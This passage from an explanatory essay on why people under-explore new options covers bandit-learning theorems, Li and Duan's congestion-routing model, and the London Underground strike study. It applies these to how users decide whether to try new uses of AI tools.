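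Users can value an episode by the sum, the maximum or the minimum of its results. The sum might suit a programmer who gets some use from each piece of code. The maximum suits a user who needs only one success, as with the CV. The minimum suits someone who relies on a car's autopilot and wants to avoid any crash, because one failure is enough to ruin the episode. The table shows how much a user loses over three attempts if she knows only of an arm that succeeds 50% of the time and not of one that succeeds 70% of the time. It leaves out the cost of each attempt.

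| What the user needs | With the 50% arm | With the 70% arm | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many successes as possible (sum) | 1.5 successes | 2.1 successes | 0.6 successes |
| At least one success (maximum) | 87.5% | 97.3% | 9.8 points |
| No failures (minimum) | 12.5% | 34.3% | 21.8 points |

The main theorem covers all three, along with any other utility that never falls when a failure turns into a success and that ignores the order of the results. It holds for every episode length of two or more, provided the cost per attempt is small enough. There is always a positive probability that the arm that looked worse at the start is really better by a clear margin, and that users nevertheless choose it no more than N times in total, where

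N = 1 + ⌊(m − 1)β/α⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. The numbers α and β describe people's initial beliefs about this arm, roughly as if they had already seen α successes and β failures. If every success rate seems equally likely, α and β are both 1 and N equals m. So when users make five choices each, there is some chance that the whole population, however large, will use the better arm at most five times.

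The proof compares the familiar arm with an optimistic estimate of the new one, which is the highest estimate a user could reach before her last choice. Suppose the familiar arm looks likely to work about two-thirds of the time, and the new arm fails on its first five trials. With all rates equally likely at the start, the estimate for the new arm is now 1/7. A user with five choices could see at most four successes before her last one, which would raise the estimate to 5/11, or about 45%. That is still below two-thirds, so no results she could get would make the new arm her best choice. She has nothing to gain by exploring it, and the next user starts from the same record and reaches the same conclusion.

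The remaining case is that she uses the new arm first and then returns to the familiar one. If the order of results doesn't matter, she would do just as well to use the familiar arm first. After that, she would have fewer choices left and so even less reason to explore. The same argument, applied to this shorter episode, shows that she would not use the new arm at all. The last step is to show that the familiar arm's estimate has a fixed chance of never falling much below its starting point. Together these results imply linear regret, again for small enough costs.

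Order matters in some tasks, such as when the first attempt is practice and only the second counts. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins proved that learning failures persist in these tasks too, but their proof covers only episodes of two choices.

Several limits affect how far this applies to real users. The main theorem covers two arms, and its extension to more arms requires two of them to look much better than the rest from the start. Both assume that everyone sees how often people have used each arm and how well it did. Researchers don't yet know what happens when people see only part of this record, even when each person makes only one choice.

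The theorem also relies on each attempt taking a little effort, so that people stop once they have what they want. This is plausible for someone writing a CV. If attempts took no effort and users could not skip a round, a user who needed only one success would have no reason to prefer either arm after an early success. If she then picked at random, this exploration would be enough for the population to learn.

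The theorem's most important limit is that the minimum probability of failure it guarantees shrinks exponentially with m. An arm that works 70% of the time fails twice in a row 9% of the time, but five times in a row only about once in 400. Users might also abandon a good arm after mixed results, so the true probability of failure could be much higher than this minimum, and nobody has worked out how the true probability depends on m. Failure can also matter less in longer episodes. Someone who needs only one success in ten attempts will get it 99.9% of the time even with the 50% arm. The theorem shows that a few selfish trials per person aren't always enough, but it doesn't show that failures are common among people who make many attempts.

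### When one person's ordinary choice is another's experiment

In all these models the users are alike, so an arm that looks bad to one user looks bad to the others, apart from differences in optimism. Real people have different needs and skills, and these differences can produce exploration that nobody intends.

The email writer never asks the chatbot for a negotiation plan because a trial would lose her 4 minutes on average. An experienced negotiator also sees a one-in-five chance of saving an hour, but she would recognise a bad plan after 5 minutes instead of 20. A trial would save her 8 minutes on average (0.2 × 60 − 0.8 × 5), so she asks for a plan for her own benefit. If it turns out well and the email writer hears about it, the email writer will start asking for plans too. Anyone else who would waste less than 15 minutes on a bad plan would also gain from a trial on average, and the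 email writer could learn from their result in the same way. If there is no such person, or if the negotiator's result isn't evidence about the plans the email writer would get, the email writer learns nothing.

The formal version is the linear contextual bandit. A list of numbers, called the context, describes what each option would offer the person who is choosing. Her average payoff is a weighted sum of these numbers:

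payoff = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d

The x's vary from person to person, and the weights θ are unknown. A greedy chooser estimates the weights from everyone's past results and picks the option that currently looks best, as myopic users would if they shared their data.

*A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit Problem* (Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) examines how much variety this requires. They let an adversary choose the contexts to make learning as hard as possible, then added a little random noise to every number in them. If all options share the same weights, greedy choice learns without any initial data. Its total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of people, so the average regret per person shrinks towards zero. Less variety makes learning slower, and halving the size of the noise quadruples their bound on regret.

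The result is weaker if each option has its own weights, because using one option then gives no information about the others. Here, Kannan and colleagues found that greedy choice needs a warm start, meaning some initial trials of every option. The number of trials required doesn't depend on how many people come later. With too few trials, in some cases regret grows linearly with the number of people, with a constant probability.

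Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, also gave each option its own weights. They required that the people who would pick a given option vary in every relevant respect, whatever people currently believe. Under this condition and some standard technical ones, greedy choice between two options learns about as fast as any method can, with regret that grows only logarithmically. Without the condition, or with more than two options, greedy choice succeeds only some of the time. The condition is demanding because it essentially makes each option the better one for a constant share of people, as Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2020) point out in *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits*. It therefore excludes cases where a new feature would be better for nearly everyone but nearly everyone ignores it.

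Raghavan and colleagues' own result holds even when one option is best for everybody. They assumed shared weights and small random variation, as in the first case above, and also that people start with known beliefs about the weights. They proved that greedy choice then does almost as well as any other method on the same problem, up to factors that grow very slowly with the number of people. This works because varied people who choose for themselves generate enough data to reconstruct what a deliberate explorer would have seen, though more slowly. Raghavan and colleagues take greedy choice to describe self-interested users who can see all earlier results. They also cite work by Acemoglu and colleagues in which learning succeeds even though later users do not see earlier users' tastes, provided each option has some minimum share of people who are inclined to prefer it anyway.

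Varied data can often replace deliberate exploration in practice as well as in theory. Bastani and colleagues cite a test by Bietti and colleagues on 524 public datasets, in which a greedy algorithm had lower regret than a wide range of exploring algorithms on more than 400. But the greedy algorithm fitted a model to all the past data, and people who skim a few reviews may learn much less.

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) identifies what separates success from failure when there are finitely many possibilities for how the payoffs work. The difference depends on whether there is a decoy, which is a possible world where the option people have settled on really is the best and gives exactly the results they observe. In the opening example, people stuck on the 50% arm can't tell whether the other arm succeeds 70% or 30% of the time. The world where it succeeds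 30% of the time is a decoy. If they knew that the two rates added up to 120%, there would be no decoy, because a rate of 50% for one arm would imply a rate of 70% for the other.

Slivkins and colleagues proved that if a decoy exists, greedy choice has a positive, though possibly very small, probability of getting stuck on it forever. If there is no decoy, the problem is easy enough that greedy choice succeeds, as does any other method that avoids options already known to be inferior. In the common types of bandit problem without contexts, they found decoys in almost every case.

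When choices come with contexts, whether learning fails depends on how far people can generalise from one result to another. In the linear model, decoys disappear if the contexts for each option vary in every dimension, independently of the other options. But Slivkins and colleagues constructed a case in which one option has a valuable feature that no other option shares, and early results make that feature look harmful. People then avoid the option, and because none of their other choices involve the feature, they never discover the mistake.

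Variety among users also doesn't help if they know only that similar choices by similar people give similar results. Decoys then exist in almost every case, however much the users differ. If success with one kind of request is evidence only about similar requests, even a very diverse group of users who ask for emails will not learn whether the model writes good negotiation plans.

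## Commuters and routes: the model and the evidence

A driver who tries an unfamiliar road gives a shared navigation app information that helps the drivers behind her, but her car also slows them down. The models of social learning described so far include only the benefit. When both effects are present, people who choose only for themselves can use an uncertain option too much as well as too little.

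Li and Duan (2025), in *To Analyze and Regulate Human-in-the-loop Learning for Congestion Games*, worked out when each of these happens. The drivers in their model are myopic, so each takes whichever road looks fastest for the current trip. Li and Duan say Google Maps and Waze work the same way, because these apps share what they know and recommend the currently fastest route. The drivers explore too little because they ignore what others would gain from their trials (uncounted benefit), not because any of them free-ride.

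### One safe road and several risky ones

Time passes in short periods. In each period a driver arrives with probability λ and picks one of several roads to the same destination. Each road has a delay that depends on the delay in the period before:

next delay = a × current delay + d (if a driver took the road)

Here d is the extra delay each driver causes, and a is the share of the old delay that carries over. On the safe road, a is a known constant below 1, so the old delay always shrinks at the same rate. On a risky road, a switches at random between a low value in good conditions and a value of 1 or more in bad ones. In bad conditions, the old delay therefore persists or grows.

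Drivers cannot observe a road's condition directly. Whoever takes a risky road reports whether she met a hazard, such as ice or a jam. Hazards are more common in bad conditions, but a driver can also meet one on a good road. The app combines all the reports into a public hazard belief x, which is the probability that the road is in bad condition. If drivers meet a hazard with probability p_H on a bad road and p_L on a good one, a hazard report changes the belief to

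x' = x·p_H / [x·p_H + (1 − x)·p_L]

With a starting belief of 50% and hazard rates of 80% and 20%, a hazard report raises the belief to 80%, and a report of no hazard lowers it to 20%. The app also adjusts the belief because the road's condition may change before the next driver arrives, so old reports gradually lose their value. Drivers therefore have to keep testing the risky roads, unlike in the earlier models, where an arm was permanently good or bad.

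### Too few trips and too many

Suppose, with invented figures, that the safe road has a delay of 18 minutes. This delay shrinks by a sixth between one driver and the next, and each car adds one minute. The risky road has a delay of 20 minutes, which will clear completely before the next driver arrives if conditions are good and double if they are bad. The hazard belief is 50%, and hazard reports are as reliable as in the example above.

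A myopic driver takes the safe road, because 18 minutes is less than 20. The next driver faces 16 minutes on the safe road (15 plus the minute her car adds) and an expected 20 on the risky one, so he takes the safe road too.

If she takes the risky road instead, his choice depends on her report. Half the time she meets no hazard, so he follows her and can expect a delay of 9 minutes (20% × 40, plus the minute from her car). When she does meet one, he takes the safe road, where the delay has fallen to 15 minutes. His average delay is 12 minutes instead of 16. Taking the risky road adds 2 minutes to her average delay and cuts his by 4. Of those 4 minutes, one comes from her staying off the safe road and three come from her report.

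Now suppose that the hazard belief is only 10% and the risky road's delay is 17.5 minutes. The myopic driver takes the risky road to save half a minute. The next driver will want that road whatever she reports, because its delay will probably clear quickly. Her report therefore doesn't help him, and her car adds a minute to his trip. Together they would save time if she took the safe road.

Li and Duan proved that the same pattern holds throughout their model. Each risky road has a threshold for the hazard belief. Above the threshold, myopic drivers may use the road less than would be best for all drivers over time, but never more. Below the threshold, the reverse is true. The threshold lies between the belief at which the risky road's delay would clear as fast, on average, as the safe road's and the long-run share of time that the risky road spends in bad condition. In their numerical example,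 the threshold is 0.45.

Congestion causes over-exploration, the excess use of risky roads. Li and Duan cite an earlier two-road model in which only the weather determines how slow the uncertain road is. Selfish drivers in that model always under-explore, as expected if a trip on the uncertain road can only help later drivers.

### How large the loss can be

Economists measure the damage from selfish choices with the price of anarchy. It is the total cost when everyone chooses selfishly, divided by the lowest total cost that anyone could achieve by directing them all, in whatever situation makes this ratio largest. Li and Duan count a minute of delay one period from now as ρ minutes today, where ρ is below 1. They proved that for myopic drivers

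price of anarchy ≥ 1 / (1 − ρ^(1/λ))

The exponent 1/λ is the average number of periods between drivers. If ρ = 0.9 and a driver arrives in every period (λ = 1), the bound is 10. If a driver arrives every other period on average (λ = 0.5), the bound is about 5.3. As ρ approaches 1, so that the future counts almost as much as the present, the bound grows without limit.

The proof relies on an example in which nobody ever explores. The safe road has a delay of 20 minutes, and it stays there because each car adds a tenth of a minute, the same amount that has cleared since the previous car. The risky road also has an expected delay of 20 minutes, which doesn't change while nobody uses it, because the chance that the delay clears balances the chance that it grows. No driver expects to gain by switching, so they all take the safe road. With ρ = 0.9, their total discounted delay is 20 × (1 + 0.9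 + 0.81 + …), or 200 minutes.

If the first driver tried the risky road and found it in good condition, the road's delay would drop to zero. As long as the good conditions lasted, each later driver would wait only the tenth of a minute added by the previous car. The total would be about 21 minutes, and the selfish total is more than nine times as high. That ratio approaches 10 as the delay each car adds shrinks towards zero.

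The figure of 10 is therefore a worst case within the model and does not measure what selfish drivers lose on ordinary roads. It requires a trial that succeeds, good conditions that last almost indefinitely and a safe road that barely clears. Li and Duan also let the probabilities of a change in conditions fluctuate unpredictably by up to σ, which makes any report less valuable. The bound then becomes (1 − σρ^(1/λ)) / (1 − ρ^(1/λ)). With σ = 0.5 and the other numbers as before, it falls from 10 to 5.5.

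The bound also depends on how drivers arrive. Li and Duan (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop Learning for Dynamic Congestion Games*, analysed a companion model in which several drivers set out in the same period. They again found severe under-exploration, and drivers could fail to learn how often the risky roads were hazardous. But the lower bound on the price of anarchy was only 2. Drivers who set out together tend to spread over different roads, so they are less likely to leave a road untested.

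### A scheme that hides information

Li and Duan (2025) propose to correct both errors by controlling what drivers can see. In their selective disclosure scheme, the app always recommends the road that is best for all drivers over time, and it never shows hazard beliefs or past reports. It usually hides current delays too, so a driver cannot see when a recommended risky road is currently slower. The app reveals the delays only when the safe road would be best but a driver without information would choose a risky one because risky roads are usually in good condition. A driver who sees a long delay on the risky road will avoid it.

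Hiding the delays all the time would not work. A driver who knew only the long-run averages might join a queue of any length, and Li and Duan proved that the price of anarchy would then be infinite. With selective disclosure it is at most

1 / (1 − ρ^(1/λ)/2)

This is at most 2, and it is about 1.8 when ρ = 0.9 and λ = 1. In the worst case, then, myopic drivers with full information incur at least ten times the lowest possible cost, while drivers under the scheme incur at most about 1.8 times the lowest possible cost. Both figures assume that the model describes the roads and drivers correctly.

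The scheme would be less effective if drivers could look up the delays elsewhere. Li and Duan's bound for this case implies that the guarantee of 1.8 still holds if at least half of the drivers rely on the one app. If only a fifth of them do, the guarantee weakens to about 3.6.

Li and Duan also ran simulations with traffic data from Shanghai, recorded every two minutes over three hours on routes from the railway station past the Bund to Shanghai Tower. The average delay under the scheme stayed within 20% of the optimum. The simulated drivers followed the rules of the model, but real drivers might not trust an app that recommends a road without showing them the delay on it.

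### What a strike taught London commuters

The routing model assumes that people choose the fastest route they know of, but it provides no evidence on how much real commuters explore. *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2015) studied a strike on the London Underground that made many people change their route for two days. The strike began on the evening of 4 February 2014 and closed 171 of the network's 270 stations for at least part of its duration, and all stations were open again on the morning of 7 February. If some commuters kept using a route they had taken only because of the strike, they presumably preferred it to their old one, which suggests that they had not been using their best route before.

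Transport for London supplied records of every journey between 19 January and 15 February, with a code for each electronic travel card so that the researchers could follow individuals. They selected the 18,113 regular commuters who travelled between 7 and 10 in the morning on every non-strike working day and on at least one strike day. They defined a commuter's usual journey as the pair of stations where she most often entered and left the network before the strike.

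Some people change their routes in any fortnight, so a simple comparison of journeys before and after the strike would overstate its effect. Larcom and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change among affected commuters with the change among the others. They estimated the equation

usual journey = personal baseline + β × after + γ × (after × affected) + error

The left-hand side is 1 on days when a commuter makes her usual journey and 0 on other days. "After" is 1 once the strike is over, and "affected" is 1 for commuters whose travel the strike disrupted. The personal baseline accounts for differences in how often people keep to their usual journey. The coefficient β captures any change that both groups share, and γ is the additional change among affected commuters.

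The records don't show where people changed trains, and the researchers could not tell exactly whose route the strike had blocked, so they tried several definitions of an affected commuter. They also repeated the comparison for 6,946 people who had made exactly the same journey every morning before the strike. They counted people in this group as switchers if they made a different journey on 14 February, the last working day in the data.

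| Who counts as affected | Extra change in making the usual journey after the strike (γ) | Extra switchers among the most regular commuters |
|---|---|---|
| People who departed from their usual journey during the strike | −5.7 points | 5.4 points |
| People whose usual entry or exit station closed | −0.9 points | 2.6 points |
| People whose travel time changed by at least 20% during the strike | −2.1 points | 1.2 points |
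| People whose travel time changed by at least 50% | −2.0 points | 1.9 points |

Larcom and colleagues prefer the definition in the top row because, under it, the unaffected group's behaviour barely changed after the strike. The other definitions put some people whose routes the strike had blocked into the comparison group, such as those who normally changed trains at a closed station, and this makes the effect look smaller. However, the top row sorts commuters by what they did during the strike, and those who changed their journey then may have had better alternatives or been readier to switch anyway. Commuters had no control over station closures, so the 2.6 points in the second row are safer evidence that the strike caused the switching. The 5.4 points are best read as the top of a range, and they are a difference between two groups, not the share of all commuters who switched.

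### Why they had not found the better route

Larcom and colleagues found signs that commuters had lacked information. The Underground map shows the order of stations but distorts distances. Covent Garden and Leicester Square, for instance, are 260 metres apart, yet many passengers take the train between them. The researchers measured how much the map distorts distances around each station. In most of their comparisons, the strike changed behaviour more among commuters who used stations in badly distorted areas. Commuters on slow lines also seemed more likely to switch, though these estimates were less precise. A line's speed is hard to judge from the map, and people may have noticed that their usual train was slow only after they had taken another.

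A commuter might know that a better route could exist and still reasonably decide that looking for it is too much trouble. Larcom and colleagues tested this explanation by estimating how much trouble would justify not looking. After the strike, the affected commuters' time on public transport fell by about 1% relative to the others', or 20 seconds on a typical morning journey of 32 minutes. They doubled this to 40 seconds a day to include the return trip and assumed that the saving would last four years. To value it, they used an estimate from research on life satisfaction that cutting daily commuting time by 44 minutes is worth about 35% of a month's pay. This gave about £380 per affected commuter, averaged over those who found a better route and those who did not.

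A commuter who correctly weighed the costs and benefits would therefore have refused to try the most promising alternative only if a single trial cost her more than £380. Larcom and colleagues considered this implausible and concluded that people experiment too little. Even if commuters discounted the future at 80% a year, the figure would be about £100. But the calculation assumes that commuters knew how much they could expect to gain, and the researchers acknowledge that people may have been too pessimistic about the untried routes. A pessimistic commuter would keep her usual route even if she planned carefully. A commuter who considered only the current journey would also keep it, even though she could use what she learned on hundreds of later journeys.

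### Did the strike pay for itself?

Larcom and colleagues also compared the time commuters lost in the strike with the time they gained afterwards. During the strike, affected commuters' journeys took 4.5 minutes longer each way. If 5% of them found a better route and used it for four years, each person in that 5% would need to save at least 37 seconds a day for the gains to exceed the losses. They compared this with the average saving of 40 seconds a day.

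The margin is larger than these two numbers suggest, because the 40 seconds are an average over all affected commuters, including the 95% who found nothing better. Averaged over the same people, the required saving is only about 2 seconds a day, so the conclusion would hold even if the true saving were much smaller. This matters because more than half of the measured difference came from slightly longer journeys among the unaffected commuters, which the study does not clearly explain.

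The four-year assumption is harder to check because the data cover only six working days after the strike. The loss figures also leave out anyone the strike kept off the network on both days, because the sample contains only people who travelled on at least one.

All of these figures, including the 18,113 commuters, 5.4 points and 37 seconds, come from the working paper. The journal version, *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2017), retains the main conclusions, including the lasting changes in behaviour, the stronger effect where the map is more distorted and the gain in the network's efficiency. It is slightly more cautious about the trouble of searching, which "alone" is unlikely to explain why people had not found better routes. The data also differ. In *Mind the gap*, a newspaper column about the published article, Ormerod reports that the researchers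 had information on nearly 100,000 commuters, that nearly half of the stations stayed open, compared with 37% in the working paper, and that the gains from the strike still outweighed the losses.

### Missed gains to oneself and missed gains to others

The strike is good evidence that people under-explore, even in a task they repeat every working day, but it is not evidence of free-riding. The commuters who switched had been missing a benefit to themselves, and habit, short-sightedness and poor information are enough to explain why. Hoelzemann and Klein could identify free-riding in the laboratory because some of their participants could learn from a partner's results and others could not. The London data contain no such comparison, so we cannot tell whether any commuters had held back in the hope that a colleague would find a better route first.

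The study also doesn't measure the kind of loss that Li and Duan describe. In their model, a myopic driver already takes the best road for her own trip, and the loss falls on later drivers. She could know exactly how much time a detour would save them and still refuse it, because she wouldn't save any time herself. For London commuters, self-interest would have been enough to make them try another route if they had known how much time a trial was likely to save them.

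## Where the comparison with commuters holds for AI users and where it fails

AI users might resemble the London commuters, who missed a benefit to themselves, or the drivers in Li and Duan's model, who ignore a benefit to others, or neither. The argument that people try too little has five premises, and each can fail separately:

1. People choose among options of unknown quality, and the quality is the same for everyone.
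2. Trying an uncertain option costs the person who tries it.
3. The result reaches other people.
4. The person deciding whether to try does not count the benefit to them.
5. Nobody else supplies the missing trials.

If all five hold, some trials would be a net loss for the person who makes them but a net gain for the group as a whole. Nobody makes those trials, so people explore too little. The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that a choice affects other people only through what they learn from it. This assumption is false for drivers whenever they slow each other down.

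| Premise | Commuters choosing a route | AI users choosing what to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Common, unknown quality | Mostly holds, since a jam delays everyone on the road | Holds in part; quality also depends on taste and wording, and changes with each release |
| 2. The person who tries bears the cost | Holds; a bad route costs minutes | Varies from seconds for a prompt to hours for an agent, and an employer may pay the bill |
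| 3. Results reach others | Holds for drivers who share an app | Holds weakly, except in some teams and online communities |
| 4. The benefit to others goes uncounted | An assumption of the model, not measured in London | Plausible, but not measured |
| 5. Nobody else supplies the trials | Usually holds; a strike once forced people to try | Often fails; employers, paid testers and hobbyists all supply some |
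| Unstated: no crowding | Fails | Mostly holds |

### Whether one person's result is evidence for another

Some qualities of a negotiation plan, such as whether it gets the law right, matter to every tenant, but tenants differ in how blunt they want the plan to be. The more a plan's value depends on taste, the less useful one user's trial of it is to other users.

The email writer gives the model a one-in-five chance of writing a plan that saves her 60 minutes, and expects a bad plan to waste 20. Suppose a colleague tries it first. With probability c, a plan that suits the colleague would suit her too, and one that doesn't would not. Otherwise the colleague's result tells her nothing. After a good report, her own chance of getting a good plan is

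c + (1 − c) × 0.2

She will ask for a plan if this is above 25%. Averaged over good and bad reports, the colleague's trial is worth 12 minutes to her if their results always agree (c = 1), 5.6 minutes if c is one-half, and about half a minute if c is one-tenth. If c is below one-sixteenth, the trial is worth nothing to her because even a good report would not change her mind.

AI users also learn less from a single result than commuters do, because they control the request but not the response. A plan may be bad because of chance or a poorly worded request. Suppose a capable model writes a good plan 70% of the time and an incapable one 20% of the time. If the user starts with a 20% belief that the model is capable, one good plan raises it only to 47%, and one bad plan lowers it to 9%. Drivers' hazard reports are unreliable in the same way. But a navigation app can't produce several versions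 of the same road, while a developer can have its model answer one request in many different ways without any extra effort from the user.

Both roads and AI models change over time. The roads in Li and Duan's model switch between good and bad conditions, while a new AI model is usually better than the one it replaces. For AI users, an old failure is therefore more misleading than an old success. Someone who stopped asking for negotiation plans two releases ago is relying on evidence about a model she no longer uses.

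Change also gives users less time to benefit from a trial. Some Microsoft engineers had access to Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, from late 2025. In spring 2026 Microsoft announced that most of them would lose access in about a month (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*). What they had learned about Claude Code's particular weaknesses presumably became much less useful to them and their colleagues.

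### What a failure costs

A myopic user who could save 60 minutes should try whenever her chance of success is above

w / (60 + w)

where w is the number of minutes a failure would waste. If she can recognise a bad answer in one minute, the threshold is 1/61, or less than 2%. Self-interest is then enough in almost every case, and an experimentation externality can hardly explain why she doesn't ask. She probably hasn't thought of asking, or greatly underrates the model.

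If the same saving depends on an agent that could waste three hours, the threshold is 75%. Many trials that would teach others something are then not worth the risk for the person making them. Prompting can also take a lot of time when a task needs many attempts. *Promptify* (2023) studied people who generate images from text, and users said that starting a new campaign could take several evenings of experimenting with prompts.

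The person who tries doesn't always pay, however. Murphy-Hill and colleagues quote a *Fortune* report about a Meta employee who averaged 281 billion tokens in 30 days, which could have cost the company more than $1.4 million. That heavy use wasn't necessarily experimentation. But an employee who pays nothing for tokens has a reason to run too many trials, just as a driver who ignores the delay she causes others may use a risky road too much. Ignoring the benefit of trials to other people has the opposite effect, so the total number of trials inside a company could be too high or too low.

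### How results travel

A driver's report goes into a shared app, which updates the forecast for the next driver. Conversations with a chatbot are normally private, but one user's discoveries can reach others through colleagues, published prompts, or later versions of the model.

*If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (Xia, Constantinides and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. One software engineer learned in a team meeting that colleagues were using an AI assistant for unit tests, small checks on individual pieces of code. "It hadn't occurred to me to do that," he said, and he then looked into it. Another worker found that a team learned a tool's limits faster if several people tried it and compared results.

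But some interviewees also took professional pride in removing every sign of AI from their work, which leaves colleagues with less to learn from. Xia and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn in which 53% of employees did not tell their employer that they used generative AI.

Image makers share their prompts much more openly. *The Creativity of Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) describes communities on Reddit, Discord and Midjourney where members post their prompts with their pictures. Participants in the *Promptify* study copied from such posts, and one praised Reddit users for documenting "what is working and what is not". In these communities, results spread about as well as they do among drivers who share an app.

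In a bandit problem, a trial reveals how good an arm is. User feedback that enters training can make the arm better, but users don't learn from it that the arm has improved. If thousands of people correct the model's negotiation plans, the next version may write excellent ones, but the benefit goes to people who were going to ask for them anyway. Someone who uses the model only to write emails still won't ask for a negotiation plan.

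The theorems on learning failure therefore apply only loosely to this channel. They rely on the assumption that everyone sees all the results, which Banihashem and colleagues call crucial. That assumption is closer to the truth for a prompt-sharing forum than for chatbot users who never see one another's conversations.

### Popular requests do not become congested

Congestion can push drivers towards alternatives even if none of them cares about learning. AI users don't face this pressure, because an email draft doesn't get worse when a million other people ask for one. A habit can therefore spread to every user without giving any of them a reason to change it.

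The lack of congestion also removes the main reason drivers sometimes explore too much, because a request for a negotiation plan doesn't delay the next user as a car does. Unless an employer is paying for the trials, the remaining effect on other people is mostly that they benefit from what the user learns, and ignoring that benefit can only lead users to explore too little. We can therefore be more confident about the direction of the error for AI users than for drivers, but not about its size.

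Some users are exceptions because they want to be different from each other. *The Prompt Artists* (2023) studied prolific users of image generators, who value unusual pictures. Some search the web for similar images to check that their work is new, and some read architecture blogs to find phrases that others have not used. A style loses value for them as it spreads, which pushes them towards alternatives much as a traffic jam pushes commuters onto other routes.

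### Who else makes the trials

Employers can order people to explore. *When Less Is More* (2026) describes a firm that set its staff a target of 200 queries to an AI assistant, after which many more people used the assistant for the first time. Every branch received the target at once, so the study cannot show that the target caused the increase. It also warns that a high target may lead people to send queries just to reach it, and they would learn little from such queries.

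Kremer, Perry and Monsour (2013), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd*, describe how managers of ranking websites must choose between trying things out on users to gather information and giving those same users good recommendations. A chatbot developer has a similar problem when the developer would learn something from giving an unusual answer, but the answer would probably disappoint the user.

Variety among users can also supply the missing trials, as long as success with one kind of request is evidence about others. AI users therefore have more sources of trials than commuters do. The fifth premise is most likely to hold for tasks that are specialised, slow to check and private, because employers' targets, paid testers and hobbyists are all less likely to cover them.

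### Three reasons for not trying

Suppose three colleagues, Ruth, Tess and Omar, have never asked a chatbot for a negotiation plan. Ruth's lease is up for renewal in June. She knows that Sam will use the chatbot to negotiate his in May, and she is waiting to see how it goes. If Sam weren't going to try it, she would. Tess has worked out that a trial would lose her four minutes on average, and she hasn't considered that anyone else could learn from it. Omar doesn't know that chatbots can write negotiation plans.

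Only Ruth is free-riding strategically. Tess is an example of the uncounted benefit, and Omar is an example of plain ignorance. In all three cases, the developer has no record of the request that wasn't made, so it can't tell from its records why the user didn't make it.

Writers on exploration often mention the first two reasons together, as Slivkins (2024) does in *Exploration and Persuasion*. But *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (2026) relies only on the uncounted benefit, so a shortage of trials is not in itself evidence that people are waiting for others.

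The reasons can be told apart by changing what people expect to see of each other's results.

| Reason for not trying | Other people's results become more visible | The user learns that nobody else will try |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic free-riding (Ruth) | Fewer trials of her own while she waits for news | She tries |
| Uncounted benefit (Tess) | No change until the news alters her estimate | No change |
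| Plain ignorance (Omar) | More trials, because he hears of the option | No change, unless the message gives him the idea |

News of someone else's results complicates the comparison because it also changes what people believe. If Sam's plan turns out well, Ruth and Tess will both start asking for plans, and if it turns out badly, neither will. Hoelzemann and Klein addressed this in the laboratory by comparing people who should have held the same beliefs. A company could instead tell a random half of its staff that they will see a colleague's results next week, and count how many people in each half try the tool before then. Free-riders who expect the results will wait for them, but people who merely ignore the benefit to others have no reason to wait.

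The people in the test should also be able to see a colleague's results without the colleague seeing theirs. Otherwise they may change their behaviour because someone is watching. In the experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), about 30% of the workers asked the researchers to leave information about their reliance on AI out of their feedback. Workers like these might use AI less if colleagues could see their results, which would look like free-riding.

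Being watched can also give people reasons to explore more, which would hide free-riding. The students in Brütt's experiment invested more when a partner could see the amount, possibly to set an example. In the model of Renault and colleagues, a player whose trials have failed may keep trying so that her partner stays hopeful. Neither motive applies if nobody sees what a person does.

People can also free-ride on strangers. *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (2019) analyses players who receive some background information whatever they do, and finds that they experiment more when they receive less of it. AI users get such information from published reviews and benchmark scores. Someone who waits for the reviews of a new model is free-riding on its testers even if she works alone, so a fair test would have to keep this information the same for both groups.

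### The nearest evidence

No published study appears to have tested strategic free-riding among AI users directly. The closest field evidence comes from Murphy-Hill and colleagues, who followed Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026. All of the engineers could use GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, but not Claude Code. For each week, the researchers recorded who opened the tool for the first time and how many of their co-workers had used it in the previous 14 days. They compared engineers within the same week and broad division, and adjusted for seniority, time at the company, coding activity and earlier use of AI.

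Engineers were more likely to try the tool if their co-workers were using it. The odds were 54% higher if at least a quarter of the people they regularly exchanged code reviews with had used it than if none had, and 82% higher if their own manager had used it. The largest difference was 216%, when more than a quarter of the engineers who reported to the same manager's manager had used it. This would raise a 2% chance of trying the tool in a given week to about 6%.

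These figures don't show people holding back when others go first, but they don't rule it out. Co-workers share tasks and get the same encouragement from managers, so they might have started at similar times without influencing each other. More importantly, free-riders stop waiting once they hear good news. A team could delay for weeks until one member tried the tool, and then all start using it, which would produce the same correlation. The data show co-workers' use but not what they learned from it, and a first use may be adoption of a tool already known to work rather than an experiment.

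Two other studies address related questions. Shaukat, Stegmann and Toma, in *How Do Organizations Learn*, ran a field experiment at the World Bank that varied whether senior or junior staff received research findings on generative AI, and what staff believed about their colleagues' adoption. Findings spread further when senior staff received them, but the experiment measured how evidence spread, not how often people tried AI for themselves. *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?* is a theoretical paper that analyses free-riding among people who contribute content used to train AI, rather than among people choosing whether to try a new use.

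An AI product can itself discourage variety, so even clear evidence of narrow use would not show that users explore less because of what they expect others to discover. *The role of interface design on prompt-mediated creativity in Generative AI* (2023) examined Pick-a-Pic, a website that collects people's preferences between generated images. Almost all its users changed topic less than once every five prompts, and 26% never did. Most users in a comparison group using the image generator Stable Diffusion changed topic immediately after their first prompt. The study attributes this difference to features of the Pick-a-Pic interface that draw attention away from editing the prompt.

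### Four kinds of user

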